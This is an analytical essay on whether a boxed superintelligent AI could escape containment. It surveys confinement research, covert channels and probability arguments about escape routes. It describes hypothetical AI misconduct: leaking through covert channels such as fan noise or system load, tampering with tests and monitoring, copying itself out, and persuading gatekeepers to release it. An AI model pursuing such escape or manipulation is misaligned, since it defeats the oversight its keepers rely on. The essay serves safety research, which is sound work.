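# Could a boxed superintelligent AI find a way out? How to reason about whether a usable escape route exists

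## What it means to box an AI, and what counts as an escape

Boxing an AI means running it inside a computing environment designed to let it affect the outside world only through channels its keepers chose. A simple box might be one computer with no network connection and a screen on which a few people read the AI's answers. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms.

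Most of the debate concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superhuman skill in one area is not enough. The chess computer Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but, as Babcock and colleagues remark, no match for people at tic-tac-toe. To describe broad superiority, they use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of skills, which includes strategic planning, hacking, social manipulation and technology research. An AI that plans and hacks well might leave its box through a security hole, and one that manipulates people well might persuade somebody to let it out. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, an essay on their report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would remain subject to the constraints of computation, information theory and physics.

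Developers usually box a new AI so they can test how it behaves before they give it access to anything important. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy pointed out in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that testing an AI of human-level intelligence or above may itself be unsafe. An AI with bad goals would have reason to falsify the results, tamper with the monitoring or store copies of itself elsewhere, so the barrier has to hold during the test.

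Few people propose boxing an AI permanently. Babcock and colleagues see the box as a tool for developing AIs that would be safe for other reasons, because they had learned human values or helped their makers correct them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, makes the same distinction between capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivational control, which shapes what it wants. He reports general agreement that capability control is a temporary measure at best.

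### Lampson's confinement problem

The technical problem of confining a program is older than the worry about superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) asked how someone on a shared computer can run another person's program without that program leaking their data. He called the borrowed program the service. Suppose the service computes taxes, and its owner may be curious about the user's income. The user can complain if the figures are wrong, but will generally see no sign if the service sends their income to its owner.

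Lampson listed ways this could happen, from crude to subtle. The service could write the data into a file that its owner can read. It could hide a message in the bill, since the owner must receive a copy. A strict format for bills cuts that leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. The service could even vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program running at the same time can detect the change in speed. That signal is noisy and may be very slow, but information theory implies that a message can get through reliably as long as the effect is not zero.

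He sorted these paths into three kinds. Storage channels are places where one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to have, such as the bill. Covert channels are features not intended for communication that can still carry information, such as the load on the system. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, about the early time-sharing system Multics, gives a simple example: one program fills up a shared resource, and another checks whether it is full. In *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, Shmatikov adds power consumption and timing, where the information is in when something happens rather than what happens. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy imagines an AI that controls its own cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code.

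Lampson first considered total isolation, a rule that the confined program may call no other program. He judged this "quite impractical", because even reading a disk or sharing the processor involves the supervisor, the program that runs the machine for everyone. He then proposed three requirements. Any untrusted program that a confined program calls must itself be confined. The customer must be able to dictate everything the confined program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The supervisor must enforce the customer's choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity. If enforcement takes too many resources, a customer willing to accept some leakage can settle for a limit on how much information the covert channels carry.

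Both sides of the current dispute can find support in this short note. Lampson thought a trustworthy supervisor was possible, and he called the number of channels it must block "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". But its designers have to list all the channels before they can block them all, and he doubted that any rigorous way of listing them exists for a system of even moderate complexity. His own list contained the channels he had been able to think of, and he asked readers to accept it as complete only for the sake of a plausibility argument.

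Steven Lipner replied to Lampson in 1975. According to Purdue University lecture slides, he concluded that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert ones seems to reduce performance unreasonably. One idea for closing the covert channels was to show each program a private clock that depended only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, since users can also tell the time from outside the system.

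Unlike Lampson's service, a boxed AI may have no accomplice outside. Lampson assumed that the service's owner knew where to look and was waiting for the message. An AI that nobody outside is listening to gains nothing by making its fan tick, so a covert channel is not by itself an escape. But an AI's keepers worry about any influence it might gain, whereas Lampson worried only about data getting out. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that when the communicating parties can reason strategically, limiting the information that leaks does not necessarily limit the harm that follows.

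### From leakproof worlds to containment engineering

The philosopher David Chalmers applied the problem to superintelligence. He considered AIs developed inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, and called this ideal a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AIs design better AIs. He concluded that a perfectly leakproof system is impossible, or at least pointless, because any AI that is useful or interesting to people must affect them. People must at least observe the AI, and observing it lets information out of the simulated world.

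The remark correctly rules out a box with no output, but it does not show that every box with an output has an escape route. An escape route is a sequence of actions open to the boxed AI that would give it influence outside the permitted channels, or release through them. A screen that shows the keepers one number a day leaks in Chalmers's sense, but it may not offer an escape route. A sound box has no escape route at all, known or unknown, so a box could in principle be sound without being leakproof. Chalmers went further and thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave its simulated world would almost certainly manage it. That claim rests on a judgement about what such a mind could do with whatever information it had, including information about human psychology. He still thought simulated worlds were worth using for earlier and weaker systems.

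Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to formalise Chalmers's problem and linked it to Lampson's. He proposed a protocol for a more secure confinement environment, hoping only that it might delay the harmful effects of superintelligence while people got some benefit from the machine.

The two papers he wrote with James Babcock and Janos Kramar moved the subject towards ordinary computer security. For the later one, they searched a public database of known software flaws. They found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in the previous two years in every major program-isolation product they checked, and new ones were appearing fast enough to suggest many more. This is good evidence that commercial isolation software of the time contained undiscovered flaws. It is weaker evidence about any particular box, since a flaw matters only if the AI can reach the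 faulty part, and a box may have other layers behind it.

### The parts of a box

A box is usually several barriers together. The mechanisms that Babcock and colleagues survey, with the people who operate them, fall into five groups:

- Software isolation. Some programming languages restrict what a program can touch. Operating systems can switch off most of their functions before risky code starts. A virtual machine gives the AI an imitation computer with its own operating system, and an emulator carries out each of its instructions in software, at a heavy cost in speed.
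- Hardware, meaning the processors, memory and graphics chips on which the AI runs. Graphics chips are a particular worry, because their control software is complicated and needs deep access to the machine. Advanced AI also tends to need many linked computers, so the box may have to enclose a whole cluster.
- The network. An air gap is a physical disconnection from the internet. It does nothing to stop an AI from corrupting the tests, the monitoring or the hardware on its own side of the gap.
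- The output channel, through which the AI sends what its keepers allow. This can be as wide as free conversation or as narrow as a few yes-or-no answers. The narrow end suits an oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, which is the subject of *Thinking inside the box*.
- Human keepers, including the gatekeeper, the person who talks to the boxed AI and has the power to release it. There need be only a few of them, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. They also work under stress, may come to sympathise with the AI, and are an obvious target for spies.

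The 2017 paper recommends layering different kinds of barriers, so that the AI can begin to probe an outer layer only after it has broken the inner ones. It also recommends tripwires, which shut the system down when they detect something suspicious. A failed escape attempt could therefore get the AI shut down. Without tripwires, it could try one thing after another and keep whatever progress it made.

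Each of these barriers makes the AI less useful or slower to work with, and Babcock and colleagues grade containment by how much inconvenience its users will accept. Heavy containment is containment that people have strong theoretical reasons to believe nothing can circumvent, such as limiting the AI to a handful of yes-or-no answers or running it entirely on encrypted data. Medium containment adds modest inconvenience, for example by wiping what the AI has learned about its researchers between runs. Light containment is what developers will adopt because it is convenient, including firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes. The isolated environments in which companies now run and test AI agents, also called sandboxes, are mostly light containment. Babcock and colleagues thought light containment was unlikely to be enough for a superintelligence.

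They also expected competition to push laboratories away from the strictest boxes, since a team that accepted such handicaps would fall behind its rivals. If a box is so strict that researchers find it unworkable, they may disable an essential part of it to get their work done. The conflict extends to the information put into the box, because an AI has to study people to learn what they value, and the same material would help it manipulate them.

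### Breaking out, being let out, and harm without escape

LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate took place, divides the keepers' task into preventing the AI from interacting with the world and preventing it from convincing someone to let it out. Failures at these two tasks call for different defences. In a physical or software escape, some barrier does not work as its designers believed, and the AI gains influence that nobody granted. In a voluntary release, a person with the authority to open the box does so, even though every barrier may be working perfectly. The AI-box experiment, a game in which one person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, covers only voluntary release.

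Some cases fall in between. Babcock and colleagues point out that the action that frees an AI can look harmless, such as when someone plugs in a cable without realizing why it matters. If the AI caused this through its permitted output, the case is closer to a release, even though the person never decided to release anything.

An AI can also cause harm through the answers it is permitted to give, which is not an escape under the definition above. Suppose the keepers ask for the design of a new material, the AI supplies one with a hidden defect, and a factory builds with it. The AI has used only the channel it was given, so even a sound box would not have prevented the damage. A harmful answer therefore does not show that the box has a way out, and the AI may be unsafe to consult even if the box is proven sound.

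This report treats the AI's motives as hostile for the sake of argument. Whether a real system would want to leave is a separate and disputed question. Babcock and colleagues start from the thesis that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek self-preservation and resources, and they note that even if the thesis is false, it gives a useful upper bound on the difficulty of containment. A box that holds an AI bent on leaving will also hold an indifferent one, at least against deliberate attempts. An AI that wants to get out may still have no means of doing so.

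### Existence, discovery and use

"Could it get out?" runs together three questions that have different answers and call for different evidence.

Whether an escape route exists depends on the box and its surroundings, including the people, not on whether anyone knows of the route. The keepers' failure to find one is poor evidence that there is none. Babcock and colleagues cite Schneier's Law, a saying among security engineers that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break.

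Whether the AI could find an escape route depends on how capable it is, what it knows about its box, how much computation it has, and whether it can experiment without setting off an alarm.

An AI may be unable to use an escape route even if the route exists and the AI can find it. The route may need more time than a test lasts, a level of access the AI never gets, or a receiver that isn't there. Lampson's load signal is an example. The channel exists on a shared machine, and a clever program might well discover it, but the signal accomplishes nothing unless another program is running at the same time and is ready to decode it.

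A route is reasonably exploitable if the AI could find, reach and use it with a fair chance of success under the limits of its box. The probability that the AI gets out by some such route is a product:

P(escape) = P(a route exists) × P(the AI finds one, given that one exists) × P(it succeeds, given that it has found one)

Two people can agree that the box almost certainly has a flaw and still disagree about whether it will hold, because the chance of escape also depends on whether the AI finds a route and succeeds in using it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a route exists with probability 0.99, the AI finds one with probability 0.3, and it then succeeds with probability 0.2. The chance of escape is about 6 percent. If the second and third figures are instead 0.95 and 0.9, as someone might assume for a superintelligence, the chance is about 85 percent.

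## The argument that a large space of actions makes an escape route likely

The case for expecting an escape route comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He made it in pieces, in essays, encyclopedia entries and a dialogue published between 2008 and 2026. Put together, the pieces come to roughly this:

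1. A boxed AI is a physical machine in the physical world, so its possible actions include everything that the machine and its output can cause, and not only the moves its designers had in mind.
2. The real world is too large and irregular for people to search it for all the good strategies, and what people know of its rules usually does not let them rule success out.
3. A superintelligence would search far more of these strategies than people can, and it might use facts that people do not know.
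4. People's failure to think of a workable escape route is therefore weak evidence that there is none.
5. With so many candidate routes, at least one of them probably works, even if each is very unlikely to.
6. So an escape route almost certainly exists.

Steps 1 to 4 concern the limits of human imagination, and most of what Yudkowsky has written on the subject supports them. Step 5 is a claim about probability, so someone can accept the first four steps and still reject it.

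### Rich domains

In a formal game of chess, a player can only make legal moves. A real game takes place between people in a room, which gives the player more options. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote, lists some of them. A player can annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, switch the pieces while the opponent is looking away, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A player who only wants what winning would bring might get it in some entirely different way.

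Yudkowsky calls a setting like the real game a rich domain. Its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to search, and the rules we know do not let us exclude outcomes. Formal chess has more positions than anyone could examine, but its rules do exclude some outcomes. For example, a player with only a king left cannot give checkmate, however skilled. Tic-tac-toe played across a table is in this sense a richer domain than formal Go, because the table, the room and the opponent are all part of it.

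The entry's main claim is that nearly every real problem is rich, or might be for all we know, since most things in the world affect many other things. But not all of these effects are useful. A pebble thrown on Earth very slightly changes the gravitational pull on the Moon, but Arbital treats this as an influence that nobody could usefully control, because no AI could plausibly isolate its effect. A boxed computer also affects its surroundings in many small ways. Some of these effects may be usable, like the bribe, and others as useless as the pebble's, but we can't tell which are which from the general claim about richness.

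It does explain that the designer of an oracle must cut the AI's options down until its domain is narrow even from the AI's own point of view, and must be sure enough of this to go ahead.

### Agents whose strategies we cannot foresee

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when we can neither think of all its possible strategies nor predict precisely what it can do, usually because it is smarter than we are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains this with the example of Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play chess at least as well by making those moves.

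An AI that is less competent than people overall can still surprise them if it searches a part of the space of actions that they find hard to handle. But greater intelligence is not always enough. Even a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, provided the perfect player really is confined to the game.

In the strong form, the agent uses facts we don't know to make plans we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them in advance. Arbital gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand bringing in cool water from a river. But they would see no reason to expect an air conditioner to work if shown a sketch of one, because they know nothing about compressors or how pressure relates to temperature. The people who invented air conditioning were biologically no different but knew more physics.

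In a similar example from an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), a chimpanzee feels safe up a tree because it cannot foresee arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. The episode also includes the reply from more sober thinkers that no amount of intelligence lets anyone do what is physically impossible.

These stories are limited as evidence about boxes because they include only cases where a surprising method existed and somebody eventually used it. A problem may also have no solution, even if we can't rule one out. An eleventh-century alchemist might have reasoned in the same way about turning lead into gold with chemicals. The alchemist could not have ruled it out, and many clever people looked for a method, but no chemical reaction can do it.

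It is also unclear how far unpredictability grows with intelligence. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, considers whether a superintelligence's strategies would stay within limits that people can follow. A human expert can watch AlphaZero play chess and mostly see what it is doing, but Davidmanheim is less sure about Go. AlphaGo's move 37 may have been impossible to understand in the terms experts then used, or it may have belonged to a new style that people can learn. He thinks the answer depends on the domain.

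Arbital gives a working version of its claim that replaces the vague "almost all" and "might be" with a number. It uses as a benchmark an oracle that reports only which statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. If a superintelligence has more complicated options than that oracle's, we should assign at least a one-in-three chance that it is cognitively uncontainable.

The figure of "at least a third" is a recommended minimum for our uncertainty and was not calculated. It is compatible with the "almost certainly" in step 6 but does not establish it. An uncontainable AI also need not have an escape route. It is an AI whose options we cannot survey, and the options we cannot survey may all be useless for getting out.

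### How much an AI could do with very little

Step 3 requires the AI to search very well even inside a box, where it sees little of the world. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a parable about this, with people in the box. Humanity in the story has an average IQ of 140 and far more people of Einstein's ability than ours does. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit a second. After about six weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which encode something like a picture, and ten years later another picture starts to arrive. From a few of these frames, physicists work out laws of motion for a universe unlike their own. Their descendants conclude that they are living in a simulation run by aliens who are not very intelligent. The humans pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them access to a computer network, and take control. By then,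 the two sides have been talking for half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens.

The story is a response to the remark that there is a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit. One bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the possibilities still under consideration. But four million bits could in principle single out one possibility from 2 to the power of four million. He complains that people hear "bounded" and imagine a modest bound.

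The parable makes a persuasive case that an intelligent prisoner with a great deal of time could infer far more about the jailers than they expected. It is not evidence that a real prison would have an escape route, because the author created the one in the story by making the aliens gullible and their computers easy to break into.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the view of intelligence behind such stories. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that each generation of language models has been more intelligent than the last, and that there is no compelling reason to expect improvement to stop just short of human ability. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in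 *The Problem*, give the example of Go, where AI went within about a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

Both replies are good support for the idea that AI will search better than people do, but they do less to answer Pinker's point about experiment. A Go program can play itself millions of times and see who won, while a boxed AI may get no such practice at escaping.

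Yudkowsky also asserts in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that a sufficiently capable mind with any medium-bandwidth channel could, without great difficulty, gain overwhelming capabilities that did not depend on human infrastructure. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that a request to invent a new technology is itself a very rich channel. They compare people checking the invention to people examining a machine built by aliens with a strong motive to trick them. The AI could escape through an invention that carried a copy of it.

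This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep an AI tightly boxed and also get a new technology from it, but it is less serious if the AI may answer only questions whose answers can be checked.

### A quiz with answers already known

People often object that nobody can say what a superintelligence could do until there is one to observe. Yudkowsky answered this objection in 2026 with a dialogue written as a television quiz, in which the host asks a sceptic and a computer security veteran about a series of feats.

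Human researchers have learned a device's secret key by filming its power light, so a superintelligence could do it too. A program can also write to a part of memory that a valid proof rules out, because real hardware can misbehave in ways that the proof's assumptions exclude. Researchers have even sent a signal from a computer stripped down to its processor, its memory and a minimal circuit board, although they needed a compromised phone nearby to receive it.

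The host then asks for the smallest solar-powered factory that could build a complete copy of itself from raw materials. The sceptic guesses that somebody has designed one ten metres across that would take a week to copy itself and would break whenever it rained. The old hand says it would be less than a thousandth of a millimetre across and would copy itself in under an hour. Small algae already come close to this. They are not much bigger, and the fastest of them copy themselves in about six hours.

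These examples are a clever answer to the sceptic's objection. If people or algae have already done something, a superintelligence could presumably do it too, so past feats set a minimum for its abilities without requiring a guess at the maximum. The last question, about what a superintelligence could do to a person by talking, has no such ready answer, and the host refers the sceptic to the AI-box experiment instead.

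The old hand answers no to one question, whether a superintelligence could travel between the stars much faster than light without first sending something ahead at an ordinary speed. The host agrees. The speed of light seems to be an extremely strict limit. The old hand also argues from astronomy that a species in which each couple had four children every hundred years would double in number each century, and with such fast travel it would soon fill the universe. The universe does not look full. Some species might choose to hide or stop growing, but nearly all of them would have to do so for the universe to look as it does.

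The astronomical part of this argument is open to doubt. If life begins so rarely that nobody else is within reach, the sky would look empty whether or not fast travel is possible. The argument from physics is much stronger and is probably enough to support the answer on its own.

This answer matters for boxes because it shows that Yudkowsky doesn't think a clever enough mind can do anything. He is willing to say that no strategy exists, however large the space of strategies, when a well-tested rule covers the case and observation agrees with it. The designer of a box could try to justify the same conclusion about escape. The quiz suggests how hard that would be, since a valid proof about the program was not enough.

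The quiz is not a fair sample of surprising ideas, because Yudkowsky picked feats that had worked. A test of how often experts wrongly call something impossible would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the results. The old hand is more careful about this than the host. When asked about the power light, he puts the chance that the feat would work on a randomly selected device at only 10 percent, even though somebody has done it to some devices.

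### The arithmetic of many unlikely routes

A defender of the argument can accept low figures like that one, because step 5 does not need any single route to be likely. Suppose there are N candidate routes, each works with probability p, and whether one works has no bearing on whether another does. Any one of them fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. So:

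P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working (p = 0.001), the chance that at least one works is 9.5 percent with 100 candidates, 63 percent with 1,000, and over 99.99 percent with 10,000.

When p is small, the chance that at least one route works depends almost entirely on pN, the expected number of working routes, because (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN). If pN is 1, that chance is about 63 percent. If pN is 10, a working route is nearly certain.

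The mathematics is sound. A keeper who finds each suggested route far-fetched and concludes that the box is safe is making a mistake, because he ignores how many routes there are. But the formula gives the right answer only if its assumptions hold, and for a box they mostly do not.

### The ceiling set by a sound box

Routes out of the same box do not succeed or fail independently, because a single barrier can block many of them. Someone with a thousand old keys may be fairly confident that one will open a door, but if there is a brick wall behind the door, he won't get through no matter how many keys he has.

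Let s be the probability that the box is sound. If it is sound, every candidate fails, however many there are. If it is not, suppose that each candidate works with probability q, independently of the rest. Then:

P(at least one works) = (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − q)^N]

The part in square brackets can get as close to 1 as we like but cannot exceed it, so the whole expression cannot exceed 1 − s. The table shows how much difference this limit makes. In every row, q is set so that a single candidate, considered on its own, still has a one in a thousand chance.

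| Chance that the box is sound (s) | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates | Ceiling (1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99% | 99% |
| 50% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 6.3% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

An expert who assessed one candidate at a time would report the same figure, 0.001, in all four rows, so such assessments cannot show which row is correct. With 100 candidates, the probability that an escape route exists hardly differs between rows, at least among the first three, but with 10,000 it depends almost entirely on the row. The argument relies on N being enormous, and that is when wrongly assuming independence causes the largest error.

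The probability that an escape route exists is 1 − s, so if the list of candidates included every sequence of actions open to the AI, the formula would have to return exactly 1 − s. Anyone who uses the simple version, holds p fixed and lets N grow without limit has already assumed that s is zero, so the result does not show that the size of the space makes a sound box impossible.

If the candidates were independent, the keepers would also learn nothing about the next attempt from a thousand failures. People who test locks or software don't reason that way. A long run of failures suggests that a lock or program may be secure, though the evidence is weaker if the testers were not very skilled.

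Defenders of the argument do better to apply the counting to s itself. A box is sound only if many assumptions about the program, the chips, the building and the people are true. Suppose there are 100 assumptions, each has a 99 percent chance of being true, and any false one opens a route. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. With 500 assumptions, it falls below 1 percent.

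This version of the argument is based on the number of ways the box could be unsound, which seems the right thing to count. It also implies that the designer should rely on fewer assumptions and check each one harder. Adding barriers helps too. If three complete barriers surround the AI, and each has an independent 37 percent chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound rises to about 75 percent. Real barriers tend to share hardware and staff, so the true gain would be smaller. All these figures are invented, but they show why two careful people could start from similar views about the parts of a box and end with very different values of s.

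### Candidates that keep getting worse

The simple formula also assumes that every candidate escape route is equally likely to work. People usually list the most promising routes first, and the chance of success may fall quickly for later ones.

Whether or not the candidate routes are independent, the chance that at least one works cannot be more than the sum of their individual chances. Suppose the best route has a 5 percent chance of working, the next 2.5 percent, the next 1.25 percent, and so on. However long the list, the sum never passes 10 percent, so the chance that at least one route works can't either. If the routes are independent, the limit is about 9.7 percent. An infinite list of routes whose chances shrink this quickly is therefore less worrying than a hundred routes that each have a decent chance.

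The result depends on how fast the chances shrink. Suppose instead that the second candidate is half as likely to work as the first, the third is a third as likely, the fourth a quarter, and so on. This list also begins with 5 percent and 2.5 percent, but its sum grows without limit, so if the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one works approaches certainty. It rises very slowly, reaching 50 percent only after more than half a million candidates and 90 percent after about 5 × 10^19. Nobody could tell with confidence from the first few entries which kind of list it was.

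The other side can reply by appealing to strong uncontainability. The list ranks routes by how promising they look to us, and an AI that knew more would rank them differently. An eleventh-century list of ways to cool a house would have put the sketch of the air conditioner near the bottom, if it had included it at all. So the routes at the bottom of our list may be a poor guide to the AI's best ideas.

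This seems right, so no one should quote the 10 percent as an estimate for a real box. But the reply does not restore step 5, because it gives a reason to distrust our small numbers without showing that they should be large.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

No one has measured p or N for any box that might hold a superintelligence. It is also unclear what counts as one candidate. Two plans that differ by a single word might count as two candidates or one, and describing the plans more finely can make N almost as large as anyone wants. Each finer description then gets a smaller share of the probability, so pN need not change.

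*Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, discusses an estimate by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and co-authors that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Suppose we treat each as a different thing a boxed AI might try on its gatekeeper. If the average chance of success is 10^−280, the expected number of successes is one in ten billion, so almost certainly none would work. If the average is 10^−265, the expected number is 100,000. These averages lead to opposite conclusions, and no observation of ordinary conversations could distinguish between them. Knowing the average wouldn't help anyway, because nearly all of the 10^270 are gibberish. We need to know whether any of the few sensible conversations would work.

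### Counting and the structure of the space

Gyges objects generally to arguments from the size of a space, such as the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein because only a tiny fraction of possible proteins do anything. Creationists may be right about how rare working proteins are, but evolution modifies proteins that already work instead of drawing them at random, and working proteins tend to resemble one another. The human proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent similar, so the step between them is short even though building either from nothing would be hopeless.

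A similar mistake in computer science would be to infer from the No Free Lunch theorems that no optimisation method is any good. The theorems state that any two methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, but the problems people want to solve are not a random selection from these. They share regularities, and methods that exploit those regularities do well.

Gyges is ultimately arguing against the claim, which he attributes to MIRI, that an AI is very unlikely to share human values because there are so many possible minds. He answers that developers do not pick minds at random either, since they start from existing systems and human data.

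The claim about minds concerns what a developer is likely to get, so the objection to it does not apply unchanged to the claim about boxes, which is that at least one of many possible actions would let the AI escape. Yudkowsky has also made this kind of existence claim about minds: if we consider all minds that a million bits can describe, a statement that some mind has a given property has 2 to the power of a million chances to be true. Gyges accepts that a large space can sometimes be used to show that something exists in principle, and says he has used such proofs himself.

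But the size of a space of actions doesn't prove that it contains an escape route unless we also know something about its structure. There are infinitely many even numbers, and none of them is odd. Similarly, an AI in a secure box could have an astronomical number of possible actions, all of which would leave it inside. So the objection does apply to step 5, though not quite in the form Gyges gives it.

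The usual reply is that structure helps the AI search. A superintelligence would study how systems like its box have failed before and look for the same weakness in this one, rather than try messages or instructions at random. A lock with a twenty-digit code has 10^20 combinations, far too many to try. But if the lock clicks each time a digit is right, a burglar can find the code in at most 200 attempts. Gyges's own point about proteins can also support this reply. If the things that work resemble one another, a good searcher can get from a partial success to a complete one.

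Gyges cites a proof by Tor Lattimore, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter that the No Free Lunch results no longer hold if simpler problems are more probable than complicated ones. In that case, a searcher who favours simple explanations has an advantage. The ideal searcher in *That Alien Message* does this by weighting every computable hypothesis by its simplicity.

I think the reply is correct about discovery, but it should not be counted as support for existence.

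Skill at searching helps an AI escape only if a route exists, just as a lock's clicks help a burglar only if some code opens the door. The chance of escape is the probability that a route exists, 1 − s, times the probability that the AI finds one if it exists. Greater skill raises only the second probability.

### Disagreement about s

Writers on both sides often take a value of s for granted. The essay *Option control* describes the ideal case as one in which an AI has no option with a non-trivial probability of leading to a takeover, so what the AI wanted would no longer matter for preventing one. This condition is a little weaker than soundness because it permits routes with a negligible chance of success. The essay observes that discussions of alignment often assume nobody could realistically achieve this condition with a superintelligence, and it examines different ways of reaching that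 view.

RAND's researchers are more hopeful. Besides the physical limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater point to, RAND has suggested that many of the safeguards that now keep people away from information might also stop an arbitrarily intelligent AI. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* quotes this suggestion and rejects it. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, got past an air gap, and people can be manipulated into defeating good encryption or a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The essay argues that if human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards, nobody should expect them to hold against a superintelligence by default.

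The examples are good evidence against a high s for ordinary secure installations, which have many users and need to exchange files with the outside. They are weaker evidence about a box designed only to contain an AI, with few keepers and a very narrow output. Stuxnet also had capable people outside working to get it in, while a boxed AI may have no such help getting out. But nobody has built such a box and tested it against anything smarter than people, so RAND's optimism is also untested.

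Yudkowsky has left the question more open than step 6 suggests. In his notes on strong uncontainability, he asks how confident anyone could reasonably be, under the best conditions, of having contained an AI in a computational sandbox with no rich output channel, and whether the figure is more like 20 percent or 80 percent. The chance that an escape route exists would be at most 80 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second, however many candidate routes there are.

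## Why an existing flaw may still not be a usable escape route

Even if every realistic box has a flaw somewhere, the AI must meet five conditions before it can use a particular flaw to escape:

- It can reach the flaw from inside the box.
- It can discover the flaw with the information available there.
- It can make the flaw work without trial and error on the real target.
- Nobody notices in time to stop it.
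- The route carries enough, in data or in influence, to matter.

The chance that an existing flaw is usable is a product, in which each probability assumes that the AI has already met the earlier conditions:

P(usable, given that it exists) = P(reach) × P(discover, given reach) × P(works, given both) × P(unnoticed, given all three) × P(carries enough, given all four)

The formula holds for any box and any AI, so the two sides can disagree only about the numbers.

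### Potential channels and real ones

Computer security engineers have long dealt with flaws that exist but cannot be used. The US National Computer Security Center's 1993 guide to covert channels distinguishes potential channels, which an analyst finds by searching a system for possible leaks, from real ones. A channel counts as real only if the analyst can also find a sequence of events in which one program sends information through it and another receives it.

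Some entries on the list fail this test. In one of the guide's examples, the operations for reading and writing a file share internal code. Part of that code could leak information, but that part runs only during a write, so a read can never trigger it.

The guide also reports that analysts working from one system's manuals missed about half of the operations that could affect or reveal one internal variable, and a third of those for another. An automated tool found the missed operations in the source code. A list of potential channels can therefore omit usable ones as well as include unusable ones. The comparison also suggests that an AI that can read its box's source code is much more likely to find a flaw than one that has seen only the manuals.

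### Influence without control

A boxed computer warms the air, draws current and exerts a tiny gravitational pull on everything else. These effects may be as useless for escaping as a thrown pebble's gravity is for moving the Moon, an example from Arbital. Over a year, the pull of a 100-gram pebble would shift the Moon by about 2 × 10^−14 metres, a tiny fraction of the width of an atom. Throwing the pebble a few metres changes that pull by less than one part in a million, which is a smaller effect than that of a passing lorry.

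Even a large effect can be useless to the agent that causes it. Someone who coughs next to a lottery machine may change which balls come out, but they can't choose a cough that makes them win. An agent influences an outcome if the outcome depends on what the agent does. To control the outcome, the agent must also know which action leads to which result, at least well enough to do better than chance.

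Air currents are chaotic, so small differences in them can grow. Some pattern of activity on the processors might warm the air in just the way that leads, through a long series of accidents, to an engineer plugging in the wrong cable. To pick out that pattern, the AI would need to know the state of almost everything in the building. If such patterns count as escape routes, nearly every box has one, and the claim that an escape route exists is true but hardly worth worrying about.

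### How much the AI could work out

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky makes a very strong claim about how much an AI could infer from little data. He writes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued in 2023 that this is wrong, or at least misleading. The first few frames rule out an enormous number of possible worlds, but each later frame adds less. More data of the wrong kind doesn't help either. For example, a 400-megapixel camera records nothing useful with its lens cap on.

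The film would not even show that masses attract each other. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The apples fall side by side without approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's law of gravity to anyone who doesn't know about the Earth. To measure the attraction between two objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

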